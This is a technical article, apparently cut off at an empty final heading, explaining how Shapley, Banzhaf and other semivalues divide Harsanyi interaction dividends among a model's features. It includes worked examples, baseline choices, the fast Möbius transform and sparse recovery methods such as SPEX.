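# How Shapley, Banzhaf and other semivalues divide interaction terms among features

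## Background: features as players, attributions and interaction terms

A feature attribution splits one output of a machine learning model into numbers, one for each of the model's inputs, or features. Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 31 per cent, while its average over all applicants is 12 per cent. An attribution divides the difference of 19 percentage points among the applicant's income, debts, job history and other features, so that a loan officer or regulator can see which features raised or lowered the estimate.

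If a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution is its own effect. Attribution is harder when features work in combination. For example, a large debt may raise the risk only when income is low, so the extra risk belongs to the pair and to neither feature alone. With only one number per feature, that joint effect must either be assigned to individual features or left out. The best-known rules for assigning it come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who work together may divide what they earn. The rules treat small combinations of features similarly but differ greatly on large ones.

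### From a model to a game

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that gives, for every set S of players, the amount v(S) they can obtain together. A model can be treated as a game in which the features are the players and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Then v(N) is the ordinary prediction, and v(∅) is the output when no features are present. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2026) does this with an image classifier, using small regions of the picture as the players. Since n features have 2ⁿ subsets, a game with five features has 32 values of v.

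Most models need a value for every feature, so absent features must be replaced by a baseline. The baseline can be a fixed value, such as grey for a missing patch of an image, or a distribution to average over. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes two ways of averaging. One takes the expected output given the values of the present features, so the absent features take values that tend to occur with them. The other draws the absent features from their own distribution, regardless of the values of the present ones. Both methods give the model's prediction when every feature is present, but they can give different results when only some are.

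Their example is the model f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, whose two features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Take ρ = 0.5 and an input with x₁ = x₂ = 1. Under both methods, v(∅) is 0.5 and v(12), the value of the set containing features 1 and 2, is 3. But v(1) is 2 under the first method, because a high x₁ makes a high x₂ more likely, and 1 under the second. As Il Idrissi and colleagues stress, no rule for dividing the output can repair a poor choice of method at this stage, and the axioms cited for one rule or another do not bear on that choice.

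The marginal contribution of feature i to a set S that does not contain it is v(S ∪ i) − v(S), the change in output when i joins S. In the example, under the first method, feature 2 contributes 1.5 when it joins the empty set and 1 when it joins feature 1. A feature has 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, one for every set of the other features, and an attribution rule combines them into one number.

### Three definitions and four axioms

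The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|),

where the sum runs over all sets S without i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets that have the same size as S. In words, average the marginal contributions to sets of each size, then average over the n sizes. There is another way to arrive at the same number. Let the features enter one after another in a random order, with all n! orders equally likely, and take the mean of what i adds on entering.

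The Banzhaf value is the plain average, in which every set counts the same:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)].

It is what feature i adds on average if a fair coin decides, for each other feature separately, whether that feature is present. With two features the two rules coincide, because each feature then has only two marginal contributions and both rules give them a weight of one half. From three features on they part. With five, the weights are these:

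| Size of the set that i joins | Number of such sets | Shapley weight per set | Banzhaf weight per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/20 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/30 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/20 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/16 |

The Shapley value puts a lot of weight on the two extremes, the empty set and the set of all other features. The coin tosses behind the Banzhaf value seldom produce either. In a model with n features, each extreme has weight 1/n under Shapley and 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ under Banzhaf, so the ratio between the two weights grows quickly with n. With 20 features, the weights are 1/20 and about 1/524,000.

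The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both semivalues. A semivalue averages a feature's marginal contributions with non-negative weights that sum to 1 and depend only on the size of the set that the feature joins. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) introduced the family in *Value Theory Without Efficiency* to find out which rules remain without the requirement that the players' shares add up to the total. They also proved that any semivalue covering games of every size is a player's expected marginal contribution when a probability t is drawn from some fixed distribution and each other player is then present independently with probability t. For the Banzhaf value, t is always one half, and for the Shapley value, t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If t always equals a chosen number q, the result is the weighted Banzhaf value.

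Four axioms serve to tell these rules apart:

- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions under the two (and doubling v doubles every attribution).
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every set containing neither of them get the same attribution.
- Null player: a feature whose marginal contributions are all zero gets zero.
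- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅).

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. Every semivalue, including the Banzhaf value, satisfies the first three, and Dubey and colleagues note that the Shapley value is the only semivalue that also satisfies the fourth. Shapley himself used only three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Shapley value*, lists as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. His efficiency axiom was stronger. It required the members of a group T to share exactly v(T) whenever nobody outside T ever makes a difference, which already implies that null players get nothing.

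Researchers disagree about whether an attribution needs efficiency. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider it the one axiom that an attribution must satisfy, because it ties the numbers to the quantity being explained. In the loan example, the parts would have to add up to the 19 points. Dubey and colleagues thought efficiency natural for fair division, but they wanted to describe a player's prospects in a given role, and the prospects of several players need not add up to a fixed sum. Someone who wants to know how much a feature typically changes the output is asking for something closer to a player's prospects than to a fair division.

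### Where the rules came from

These ideas come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953. According to Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, Shapley first asked what a player may reasonably expect from playing a game, but the demand for efficiency and equal treatment made his answer more of a norm for fair division. In 1959, John Harsanyi proposed that every coalition has a dividend, positive or negative, which its members divide among themselves. He developed the idea further in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963). Hart's *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets* recounts that Harsanyi wanted a solution for games in which players cannot freely transfer their gains to one another. For the simpler games in which they can, he showed that splitting each dividend equally among the coalition's members gives the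 Shapley value.

The Banzhaf value comes from a legal argument about voting. In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf attacked weighted voting, the practice of giving some members of a council more votes than others, arguing that the number of votes a member holds is a bad guide to that member's power. Banzhaf (1968) explained his measure of power in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*. It treats all possible combinations of votes as equally likely, and a voter's power is the fraction of them in which that voter could change the outcome by voting the other way. Lionel Penrose had proposed essentially the same measure in 1946. Banzhaf applied it to the American Electoral College and found that a voter in New York State had 3.312 times the power of a citizen elsewhere in the country. By then New York's highest court had adopted some of his reasoning and ruled against two weighted voting plans.

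Let v(S) be 1 if a motion passes when exactly the voters in S support it, and 0 if it fails. A voter's marginal contribution is 1 where that vote swings the result and 0 otherwise, so the plain average of marginal contributions is Banzhaf's fraction. The Shapley value's counterpart in voting is the Shapley-Shubik index. According to *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, the Banzhaf index counts a voter's swings, while the Shapley-Shubik index counts the orders of support in which the voter is pivotal.

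Dubey, Neyman and Weber placed the two rules in a single family in a 1981 journal paper. Weber's *Probabilistic values for games* (1988) traces how each of Shapley's axioms narrows the choice of rule until only the Shapley value is left. These rules entered machine learning in the 2010s, chiefly through SHAP, a method that computes Shapley values for a single prediction. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe the original form of SHAP as using the first of the two averaging methods above.

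### Interaction terms

Harsanyi's dividends make it possible to say exactly what a joint effect is. Start with two features. Let the output be 10 with neither present, 14 with only feature 1, 13 with only feature 2, and 25 with both. Feature 1 adds 4 by itself and feature 2 adds 3, which would bring the output to 17. The other 8 appear only when both are there. This remainder is the dividend of the pair:

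a(12) = v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅) = 25 − 14 − 13 + 10 = 8.

The last term is added because v(1) and v(2) each include the starting value of 10, so subtracting both removes it twice instead of once.

Dividends can be negative. If a model receives both a person's age and date of birth, either one alone may raise the output from 10 to 14, and adding the other may leave it at 14. The dividend of the pair is then 14 − 14 − 14 + 10 = −4, which corrects for counting the same information twice. Dividends also depend on the value function. For the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at the input considered earlier, the first way of averaging gives a(12) = 3 − 2 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the second gives 3 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The interaction changes sign only because absent features are treated differently. A dividend is therefore a property of the model together with a baseline, and a statement that two features "interact"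 is incomplete unless it specifies the baseline.

For a larger set, subtract from its value the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it, including a(∅) = v(∅). With three features this comes to

a(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅),

and for any set T to the inclusion-exclusion formula

a(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) v(S), where the sum runs over all S inside T, including T and the empty set.

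The number k of features in T is the order of the dividend. Machine learning researchers also call the Harsanyi dividend a(T) a "Harsanyi interaction" or "Möbius coefficient". Game theorists usually set v(∅) to 0 by convention, but a model's output with no features present need not be 0, so it is safer to keep v(∅) in the formulas.

The formula also runs backwards. Given the dividends, the output for any set S is

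v(S) = Σ a(T), where the sum runs over all T inside S.

A term contributes in full once all its features are present and nothing before that. The simplest case is the unanimity game of T, where v(S) is 1 if S contains every member of T and 0 otherwise. Its only nonzero dividend is a(T) = 1. As Dehez recalls, Shapley showed in 1953 that every game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, and the weights are the dividends. The 2ⁿ dividends therefore hold the same information as the 2ⁿ outputs, while an attribution loses some because it has only n numbers. Because semivalues are linear, how a semivalue divides each unanimity game determines its attributions for every model.

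### Five features and a term of 20

A small example will serve for comparing the rules. A model has five features and only three dividends that are not zero:

a(1) = 3, a(12) = 2, a(2345) = 20.

Suppose a model's output is v = 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + 20x₂x₃x₄x₅, where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. With no features present, the output is 0. Feature 1 alone gives 3, and features 1 and 2 together give 5. Adding features 3 and 4 leaves the output at 5. Adding feature 5 as well raises it to v(N) = 25, where N is the set of all five features.

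The 3 plainly belongs to feature 1. The 2 belongs to features 1 and 2 jointly, and giving each of them half is fairly uncontroversial. But most of the output comes from a single term of order four, which vanishes if any one of its features is absent. Feature 3, for example, could join 16 sets of other features. Its marginal contribution is 20 for two of them, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5}, and zero for the other fourteen. One could call feature 3 essential because the model loses 20 of its 25 points without it, or nearly irrelevant because it adds nothing to most sets.

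The Shapley value divides the 20 equally among the four features, so each gets 5. The Banzhaf value gives each feature 2.5, which leaves 10 unassigned.

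## Computing a model's interaction terms

The five-feature model's formula gave its dividends directly, but for most models an analyst has to compute them from the model's outputs on masked inputs. The calculation can be exact for up to about 20 features. It takes five steps: choose the output to explain, choose the value function, evaluate it on all 2ⁿ sets, turn the values into dividends, and check that the dividends add up to v(N). The choice of output and the choice of value function can each change the sign of an interaction.

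### Choosing the output and the features

For a classifier, the output could be the probability p of a class, its logit ln(p/(1 − p)), or the loss −ln p, which is small when the correct class has a high probability. The ready-made games in the software package *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues) use a model's output, its loss or the entropy of its prediction. For generated text, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the perplexity of the model's original answer, which rises as masking makes that answer less probable.

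In a model whose logit is −3 + 2x₁ + 2x₂, where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, the two effects add on the logit scale, so the dividend of the pair is 0. The probabilities are 0.047 with neither feature, 0.269 with either one and 0.731 with both, which gives a(12) = 0.731 − 0.269 − 0.269 + 0.047 = 0.24. If the class is the correct one, the loss falls from 3.05 to 1.31 with one feature and to 0.31 with both, which gives a(12) = 0.31 − 1.31 − 1.31 + 3.05 = 0.74. Since a lower loss is better, this positive dividend means that the features help less together than their separate effects would suggest. The same model therefore has a synergy in probability, a redundancy in loss and no interaction in the logit. The logit is the natural choice for studying how a model combines evidence. Someone who acts on the probability, like the loan officer, may prefer an explanation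 of the probability.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as a feature. Butler and colleagues use single words for film reviews and whole sentences for questions about Wikipedia articles. Coarser features leave far fewer sets to evaluate, but any interaction between words in the same sentence becomes part of that sentence's own term.

Il Idrissi and colleagues require only that the value function equal the chosen output when every feature is present. Many value functions meet this requirement, and the effect of the choice on the dividends is easier to see once there is a way to compute them.

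### The fast Möbius transform

Evaluating v is the slowest step. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, and at a hundredth of a second per model run, evaluating v on all of them takes about three hours. Thirty features would take four months.

Computing the dividends from the values takes little computation by comparison. Applying the inclusion-exclusion formula to each set separately would require adding 3ⁿ terms, about 3.5 billion for n = 20. The fast Möbius transform reuses partial results and needs only n·2ⁿ⁻¹ subtractions, about 10.5 million. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, compare it to the fast Fourier transform, which saves work in a similar way.

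The transform processes one feature at a time, in any order. For each feature i, it takes every set that contains i and subtracts from its entry the entry of the same set without i. After the last feature, the entry for each set T is a(T). The new entries can overwrite the old ones, because the pass for a feature never changes the entries it subtracts.

As an example, take the two-feature model from before, with outputs 10, 14, 13 and 25, and add a third feature:

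| Set | v | After feature 1 | After feature 2 | After feature 3: dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 13 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 25 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 13 | 16 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 23 | 13 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| 123 | 30 | 17 | 11 | 3 |

In the last row, the first pass gives 30 − 13 = 17, the marginal contribution of feature 1 to features 2 and 3. Without feature 2, that contribution is 6, so the second pass gives 17 − 6 = 11, the amount by which feature 2 raises feature 1's contribution. Without feature 3, feature 2 raises it by 8, so the third pass gives 11 − 8 = 3, the dividend of all three features. Feature 3 has an effect only when feature 1 is present.

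The last column adds up to 30, which is v(N). The dividends of all subsets of any smaller set must also add up to that set's value. For features 1 and 3, the sum is 10 + 4 + 0 + 2 = 16. Checking these sums catches mistakes in the arithmetic or the numbering of the sets, but not a bad choice of baseline. The package of Muschalik and colleagues includes an exact calculator for these terms. They define games so that v(∅) is 0, so their terms add up to the original v(N) − v(∅), which is 20 here.

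### AND, OR and product

Some simple rules produce recognisable patterns in the dividends. For example, an AND rule, which outputs 1 when all k features are present and 0 otherwise, is a unanimity game, so it has a single nonzero dividend, equal to 1.

An OR rule outputs 1 when at least one of the k features is present. It can be written as 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x_k), where each x is again 1 for present and 0 for absent. Multiplying out the brackets gives every non-empty subset a dividend, +1 if its size is odd and −1 if it is even. With three features, each single feature has a dividend of +1, each of the three pairs has −1 and the triple has +1, which add up to 1. With ten features there are 1,023 non-zero dividends. A model that outputs 1 when any of ten equivalent features is present therefore has an interaction of order ten, as large in magnitude as the effect of any feature alone.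 A long list of terms of equal size whose signs alternate with their order is a reason to suspect redundancy.

Products depend on the baseline. Let the model be the product x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ now stand for the actual feature values, and let b₁ and b₂ be the values that replace them when they are absent. Then

a(∅) = b₁b₂, a(1) = (x₁ − b₁)b₂, a(2) = b₁(x₂ − b₂), a(12) = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂).

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, a baseline of zero gives a single dividend, a(12) = 12. With a baseline of 1 for both features, the same 12 splits into 1 for the empty set, 2 for feature 1, 3 for feature 2 and 6 for the pair. Feature 1 now has an effect of its own because the baseline value of feature 2 is no longer zero.

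*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows how the values that replace absent features affect the attributions. Its example model is w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), with w a constant, again at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4. Replacing absent features by 2 and 3 makes the product zero unless both features are present, so the only nonzero dividend is w, and each feature has a Shapley value of w/2. Replacing them by 1 and 1 gives dividends of 2w for the empty set, −4w for x₁, −3w for x₂ and 6w for the pair, and the Shapley values become −w and 0. The paper also proves that m wrong baseline values can split one such product into as many as 2ᵐ terms. For example, a product of four features with two wrong values can split into one term of order two, two of order three and one of order four.

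To fix this, Ren and colleagues look for the baseline that produces the simplest set of terms. They scored several ways of masking by how much of the original interactions survived and how much new interaction appeared, so lower scores are better. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, replacing pixels with their mean scored 0.30, filling them in from the visible pixels 0.38, blurring them 0.42 and setting them to zero 1.17. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the mean was the worst of these four at 0.80 and filling in from the visible pixels was the best at 0.40. Baselines they learned from the network itself scored lowest on both, at 0.22 and 0.12, but this is less impressive than it looks because the score measures much the same thing as their definition of a good baseline. The formula for the product above shows which baseline is right, but nobody knows the right one for a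 trained network. Preferring the baseline with the fewest terms assumes that the network computes only a small number of ANDs.

### One model, three sets of dividends

Averaging over a distribution avoids picking a single stand-in value, but the choice of distribution matters just as much. The conditional value function uses a distribution that depends on the present features' values, and the interventional value function uses one that does not.

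We can compute the dividends of the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ from the last section for any correlation ρ between the two features. With both features absent, the interventional and conditional values are both ρ, the average of x₁x₂. With only feature 1 present, the interventional value is x₁, since x₂ averages to zero. The conditional value is x₁ + ρx₁ + ρx₁², since x₂ averages to ρx₁. Subtracting as before gives the first two rows below. The third row replaces absent features with zero. The last column shows the dividends for the empty set, feature 1, feature 2 and the pair in the earlier example, where x₁ = x₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.5.

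| Value function | a(∅) | a(1) | a(12) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | ρ | x₁ + ρ(x₁ + x₁² − 1) | x₁x₂ − ρ(x₁ + x₂ + x₁² + x₂² − 1) | 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, −0.5 |
| Interventional | ρ | x₁ − ρ | x₁x₂ + ρ | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 |
| Baseline of zero | 0 | x₁ | x₁x₂ | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

Every row of the example adds up to 3, so all three sets of dividends pass the check on v(N). The three sets are the same only when ρ = 0. Il Idrissi and colleagues object to the conditional version because its attributions depart from the model's formula. They favour a more elaborate value function, built on what they call oblique projections, which gives feature 1 a Shapley value of x₁ + x₁x₂/2. A baseline of zero gives the same result in this example.

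An even simpler model outputs x₁ and ignores a second, correlated feature, x₂. Its conditional dividends are x₁ for feature 1, ρx₂ for feature 2 and −ρx₂ for the pair, so a model that uses one feature appears to contain an interaction of order two. These dividends make sense as a description of what the features reveal about the output, since x₂ carries information about x₁, but they are misleading about what the model computes. The interventional dividends of feature 2 and of the pair are both zero, but computing them may require running the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data, where its behaviour may mean little.

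### How large and how noisy a term can be

Even after the output and the value function are chosen, ranking interactions of different orders by the size of their dividends favors larger sets. A dividend of order k is a sum of 2ᵏ outputs, half with a plus sign and half with a minus sign. If v always lies between 0 and 1, the dividend can therefore be as large as 2ᵏ⁻¹, which is 512 at order ten. It reaches this limit when v is 1 on every subset with a plus sign and 0 on the others, which makes v a parity function. With three features, such a model has dividends of 1 for each single feature, −2 for each pair and 4 for the triple, which add up to 3 − 6 + 4 = 1. The triple's dividend is correct, but it is four times the model's largest output, and most of it only cancels other terms.

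Noise grows in a similar way. The value v(S) is often an estimate, such as an average over a few hundred randomly drawn baselines. A dividend of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ of these values, and their variances add whatever the signs. If each v(S) has independent noise with variance s², the dividend's noise has variance 2ᵏ·s² and standard deviation 2^(k/2)·s. At order ten, the standard deviation is 32 times that of a single output.

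Suppose a model has 20 features and outputs between 0 and 1, each estimated with a standard deviation of 0.01. There are 184,756 sets of ten features, and the noise in each set's estimated dividend has a standard deviation of 0.32. If the true dividends of these sets were all zero and the noise were normally distributed, about 330 of the estimates would still be larger than 1 in absolute value. Reducing the standard deviation of the noise in these dividends to 0.01 would take 1,024 times as many draws for every set.

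When the noise comes from drawing baselines at random, a fix that takes less computation is to draw one list of baselines and use it for every set S. The errors are then no longer independent, and the estimated dividend is the average of the exact dividends for each baseline. Its error depends only on how much the dividend varies between baselines. With a single fixed baseline and a deterministic model, only rounding error remains.

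### When there are too many sets

A 100-word paragraph has about 10³⁰ subsets of words. Nobody can evaluate v on all of them, so every workable method assumes something about which dividends are large.

The simplest assumption is a limit on the order of the interactions. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (Tiwary et al., 2026) studies k-additive games, in which all dividends above order k are zero. For a fixed k, the number of remaining coefficients grows only like nᵏ. With 100 features there are 5,051 sets of at most two features, counting the empty set, and 166,751 of at most three. The low-order dividends are exact even if the assumption is false, because a(T) depends only on the values of v for subsets of T. If they don't add up to v(N), some higher-order dividends must be nonzero. In the five-feature model of the last section, the dividends up to order two add up to 5, while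 v(N) is 25. The drawback of computing only low-order dividends is that all the runs use inputs with nearly every feature masked, which are the least like the model's training data.

An analyst can instead fit the low-order terms by regression to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs. The fitted terms then absorb part of any higher-order terms, so they are no longer strictly dividends.

Decision trees need no such limit, because their structure rules out most interactions. With a fixed baseline, each leaf contributes a product with one factor for each feature tested on the path to it. If the input passes the leaf's tests on a feature and the baseline fails them, the factor is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. If only the baseline passes, the factor is 0 when the feature is present and 1 when it is absent. If both pass, the factor is always 1, and if both fail,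 the leaf contributes nothing. Multiplying out these products gives the exact dividends, and none can involve more features than the longest path has tests. When an ensemble adds up many trees, its dividends are the sums of the trees' dividends. A program can compute all of these from the stored trees without running the model again. The package of Muschalik and colleagues includes a related method, TreeSHAP-IQ, which computes Shapley-type interactions for random forests and boosted trees.

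For other models, sparse recovery searches for a small number of large terms without checking every candidate. Kang and colleagues (2024) assume that only K dividends are non-zero. Their algorithm runs the model on a small, designed family of masks and applies the fast Möbius transform only to those outputs. Each result is the sum of the dividends of a group of sets, and if K is small, many groups contain only one non-zero dividend.

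To find out which set of features a dividend belongs to, the algorithm repeats the measurement with chosen features masked throughout. Suppose the sum for a group is 20. If masking feature 3 reduces the sum to 0, feature 3 belongs to the set. If the sum stays at 20, feature 3 does not belong to the set, and any other value means the group contains several non-zero dividends. The algorithm then subtracts each dividend it has identified from the other groups that contain that dividend, which often leaves another group with only one unknown.

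Testing features one at a time takes on the order of K·n model runs. If no interaction has more than t features, the algorithm can mask many features at once, which reduces the count to the order of K·t·log n. Masking features in groups follows an idea from Robert Dorfman, who pointed out in 1943 that pooling soldiers' blood samples would reduce the number of syphilis tests. The method saves little on small inputs. For a six-word sentence with four non-zero dividends, it used 56 of the 64 possible masks. In a simulation with 1,000 features, it recovered all 100 non-zero dividends from about 100,000 masks. The proofs assume that the non-zero dividends are scattered at random over the possible sets. Kang and colleagues doubt that this holds for language, where words with a strong pair interaction tend to appear together in larger interactions too.

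Noise proved a more serious obstacle. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, report that the earlier algorithm fails in practice because the step from outputs to dividends amplifies noise, as the 2ᵏ·s² rule would lead one to expect. Their new method, SPEX, searches for Fourier coefficients instead, the weights in an expansion of v into parity functions. Small errors in v stay small in these coefficients. Afterwards a formula that Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, derive turns them into dividends:

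a(T) = (−2)ᵏ Σ F(S), where F(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S and the sum runs over all sets S that contain T.

The conversion still magnifies any error in the coefficients that SPEX keeps, because of the factor 2ᵏ. SPEX helps by setting all the other coefficients to zero, which removes their noise along with any small true effects.

SPEX finds the features behind a coefficient by changing the masks in a planned way and recording whether the coefficient's sign flips. It treats the pattern of signs as a message in an error-correcting code, so it can tolerate a few wrong signs. For n features, it needs about C·2ᵇ·t·log n model runs, where t is roughly the highest order it can find. Kang and colleagues used C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5 in their experiments. Butler and colleagues put the number of runs at about 20,000 for 100 features, and with the same settings 1,000 features would need only 50%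 more.

SPEX needs the Fourier coefficients to be few and of low order, and Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail otherwise. A model with few dividends may not meet this condition, since an AND over ten features has a single dividend but 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal size. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) rates SPEX as highly transferable because it needs only a model's inputs and outputs, but notes that tests so far cover only a handful of datasets.

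ProxySPEX, the method of Butler and colleagues, also assumes that a large high-order Fourier coefficient comes with large coefficients for its subsets, a pattern they observed in language models. It runs the model on α·n·log₂n random masks, with α between 2 and 8 in their experiments, and fits boosted decision trees to the outputs. It then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest, about 200 in two of their tasks. ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with roughly a tenth of the model runs. In simulations, the trees did worse on functions with a few large terms whose subsets had none.

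| Method | Assumption | Model runs | With 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sets | none | 2ⁿ | about 10³⁰ |
| Orders up to two | higher-order dividends are negligible | 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 | 5,051 |
| Tree structure | the model is a tree or a sum of trees | none | none |
| Sparse Möbius transform | K non-zero dividends of order at most t, placed at random | of the order of K·t·log n | depends on K and t |
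| SPEX | few Fourier coefficients, of low order | about C·2ᵇ·t·log n | about 20,000 |
| ProxySPEX | large high-order Fourier coefficients come with large lower-order ones | α·n·log₂n | 1,300 to 5,300 |

SPEX and ProxySPEX can miss a large AND over many features because their masks hide about half the features at random. All ten features of a ten-way AND are present in only one mask out of 1,024, so a sample of 5,000 masks would contain about five such cases. The usual measure of success has the same weakness, because it is the share of the variation in v over random masks that the recovered terms reproduce. If a model has one feature that adds 3 to the output and an AND over ten other features that adds 20, a method that found only the single feature would still reproduce 85 per cent of the variation. With every feature present, though, it would predict an output of about 3 where the model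 gives 23. Comparing the sum of the recovered terms with v(N) would reveal the error and takes only one more model run.

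## Working out the share each rule gives to a member of an interaction

Every semivalue can be computed from a model's dividends by adding up a fraction of each dividend whose set contains the feature. For a given semivalue, the fraction depends only on the order of the dividend. Deriving these fractions takes little more than the definition of a dividend and some counting.

### From marginal contributions to shares

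The output for a set S is the sum of the dividends of all sets inside S. When feature i joins S, the output therefore changes by the dividends of the sets that i completes, meaning those that contain i and whose other members are already in S:

v(S ∪ i) − v(S) = Σ a(T), where the sum runs over all T inside S ∪ i that contain i.

In the five-feature model with a(1) = 3, a(12) = 2 and a(2345) = 20, feature 2 raises the output by 2 when it joins features 1 and 3, because it completes only the pair of 1 and 2. When it joins all four other features, it also completes the set of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the output rises by 22.

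A semivalue averages these changes, and its weights can serve as the probabilities of drawing each S at random. The dividend of a k-feature set T then enters feature i's average exactly when the random set contains the other k − 1 members of T. The semivalue of feature i is therefore

ψᵢ = Σ c_k · a(T), where the sum runs over all sets T that contain i and k is the order of T,

and c_k is the probability that k − 1 particular other features are already present. This probability doesn't depend on which features they are, because the weights depend only on the size of S, so all members of T get the same share. (Rules without symmetry can divide a term unequally.) For k = 1 nobody else has to be present, so c₁ = 1 and every semivalue gives a feature the whole of its own term.

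The Shapley value averages over random orders in which the features enter. In each order, the whole dividend of T goes to the member of T that enters last. Each of the k members is last equally often, so each gets 1/k of the dividend on average. Under the Banzhaf value, each of the other features is present independently with probability 1/2. A member gets the dividend only when the other k − 1 members of T are all present, so its average share is 1/2^(k−1).

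For other semivalues on a fixed number n of features, the shares come from the size weights. Let w_s be the weight of each single set of s features. A set that contains the other k − 1 members of T may also contain j of the n − k features outside T, and there are C(n−k, j) ways to choose them. Adding up the weights gives

c_k = Σ C(n−k, j) · w_(k−1+j), where j runs from 0 to n − k.

Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto, in *Axiomatic characterizations of generalized values*, prove a more general version that measures the influence of whole groups of players. This formula is the case where the group has one player. With five features and a term of order four, the formula adds only two weights, those for sets of three and four features. Under Shapley, the weights are 1/20 and 1/5, which add up to 1/4. Under Banzhaf, they are 1/16 each, which add up to 1/8. Multiplying these sums by 20 gives the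 shares of 5 and 2.5 from the earlier example.

The weights sum to 1 when each set is counted once, so when adding by size, w_s has to be multiplied by the number of sets of that size. Without this multiplication, the five Shapley weights for n = 5 sum to only 0.53. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) omits the multiplication from its general definition but lists the correct weights for Shapley and Banzhaf.

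### One distribution for every number of features

Nothing so far prevents the shares from changing with n, the number of features. For example, a rule could average a feature's marginal contributions to sets of exactly one other feature. Each member of a pair then gets 1/(n − 1) of the pair's dividend, because that is the chance that the set contains the other member. With three features, the share is 1/2. Adding two features that the model ignores lowers it to 1/4, even though the model still computes the same thing.

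Dubey and colleagues exclude such behaviour by asking for a single rule that covers games of every size. An ignored feature d then can't affect the other attributions. Each set S in the smaller game corresponds to two sets in the larger one, S and S ∪ d, and feature i makes the same marginal contribution to both. The old weight must therefore be the sum of the two new ones:

w_s(n) = w_s(n+1) + w_(s+1)(n+1).

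For example, the Shapley weight for a set of size zero is 1/2 with two features and 1/3 with three, and the weight for a set of size one with three features is 1/6. The two three-feature weights add up to 1/2, which matches the two-feature weight as required. Because the weights are related in this way, the features outside T can be removed one by one without changing what the members of T receive, so c_k does not depend on n.

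The theorem of Dubey and colleagues, which describes such a rule by a randomly drawn probability of presence, goes much further. If q stands for that probability, every semivalue for games of all sizes has exactly one distribution of q, and every distribution between 0 and 1 yields a semivalue. The weight of a set of size s is the average of qˢ(1 − q)^(n−1−s) over the distribution. Given q, all k − 1 partners are present with probability q^(k−1), and so

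c_k = the average of q^(k−1).

A semivalue's shares are thus the moments of its distribution. Each member of a pair gets the mean of q, each member of a triple gets the mean of q², and so on.

Dubey and colleagues give two proofs. One starts from the rule for adding an ignored feature, which makes every weight a repeated difference of shares. The probability that k − 1 particular features are present and one other is absent is c_k − c_(k+1). If two others are absent, it is c_k − 2c_(k+1) + c_(k+2), and the pattern continues with the binomial coefficients. Since these differences are probabilities, none can be negative. Felix Hausdorff proved that a sequence that starts at 1 and has no negative differences of this kind consists of the moments of exactly one distribution on the interval from 0 to 1.

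The other proof treats the features as an infinite sequence of yes-or-no events, each feature being present or absent, whose joint probabilities stay the same if the features swap names. Bruno de Finetti showed that any such sequence behaves like tosses of a coin whose bias, q, is itself random. The sequence has to be infinite. If there are only two features and exactly one is present each time, no random coin can reproduce the pattern, because any coin will sometimes land the same way twice.

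One result below depends on whether a rule is defined for a fixed number of features n or for all n, and the terminology for this distinction varies. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) uses "semivalue" only for rules that cover every n and calls the wider family "probabilistic values". Weber used that name for a family that also includes rules without symmetry.

### Reading off the shares

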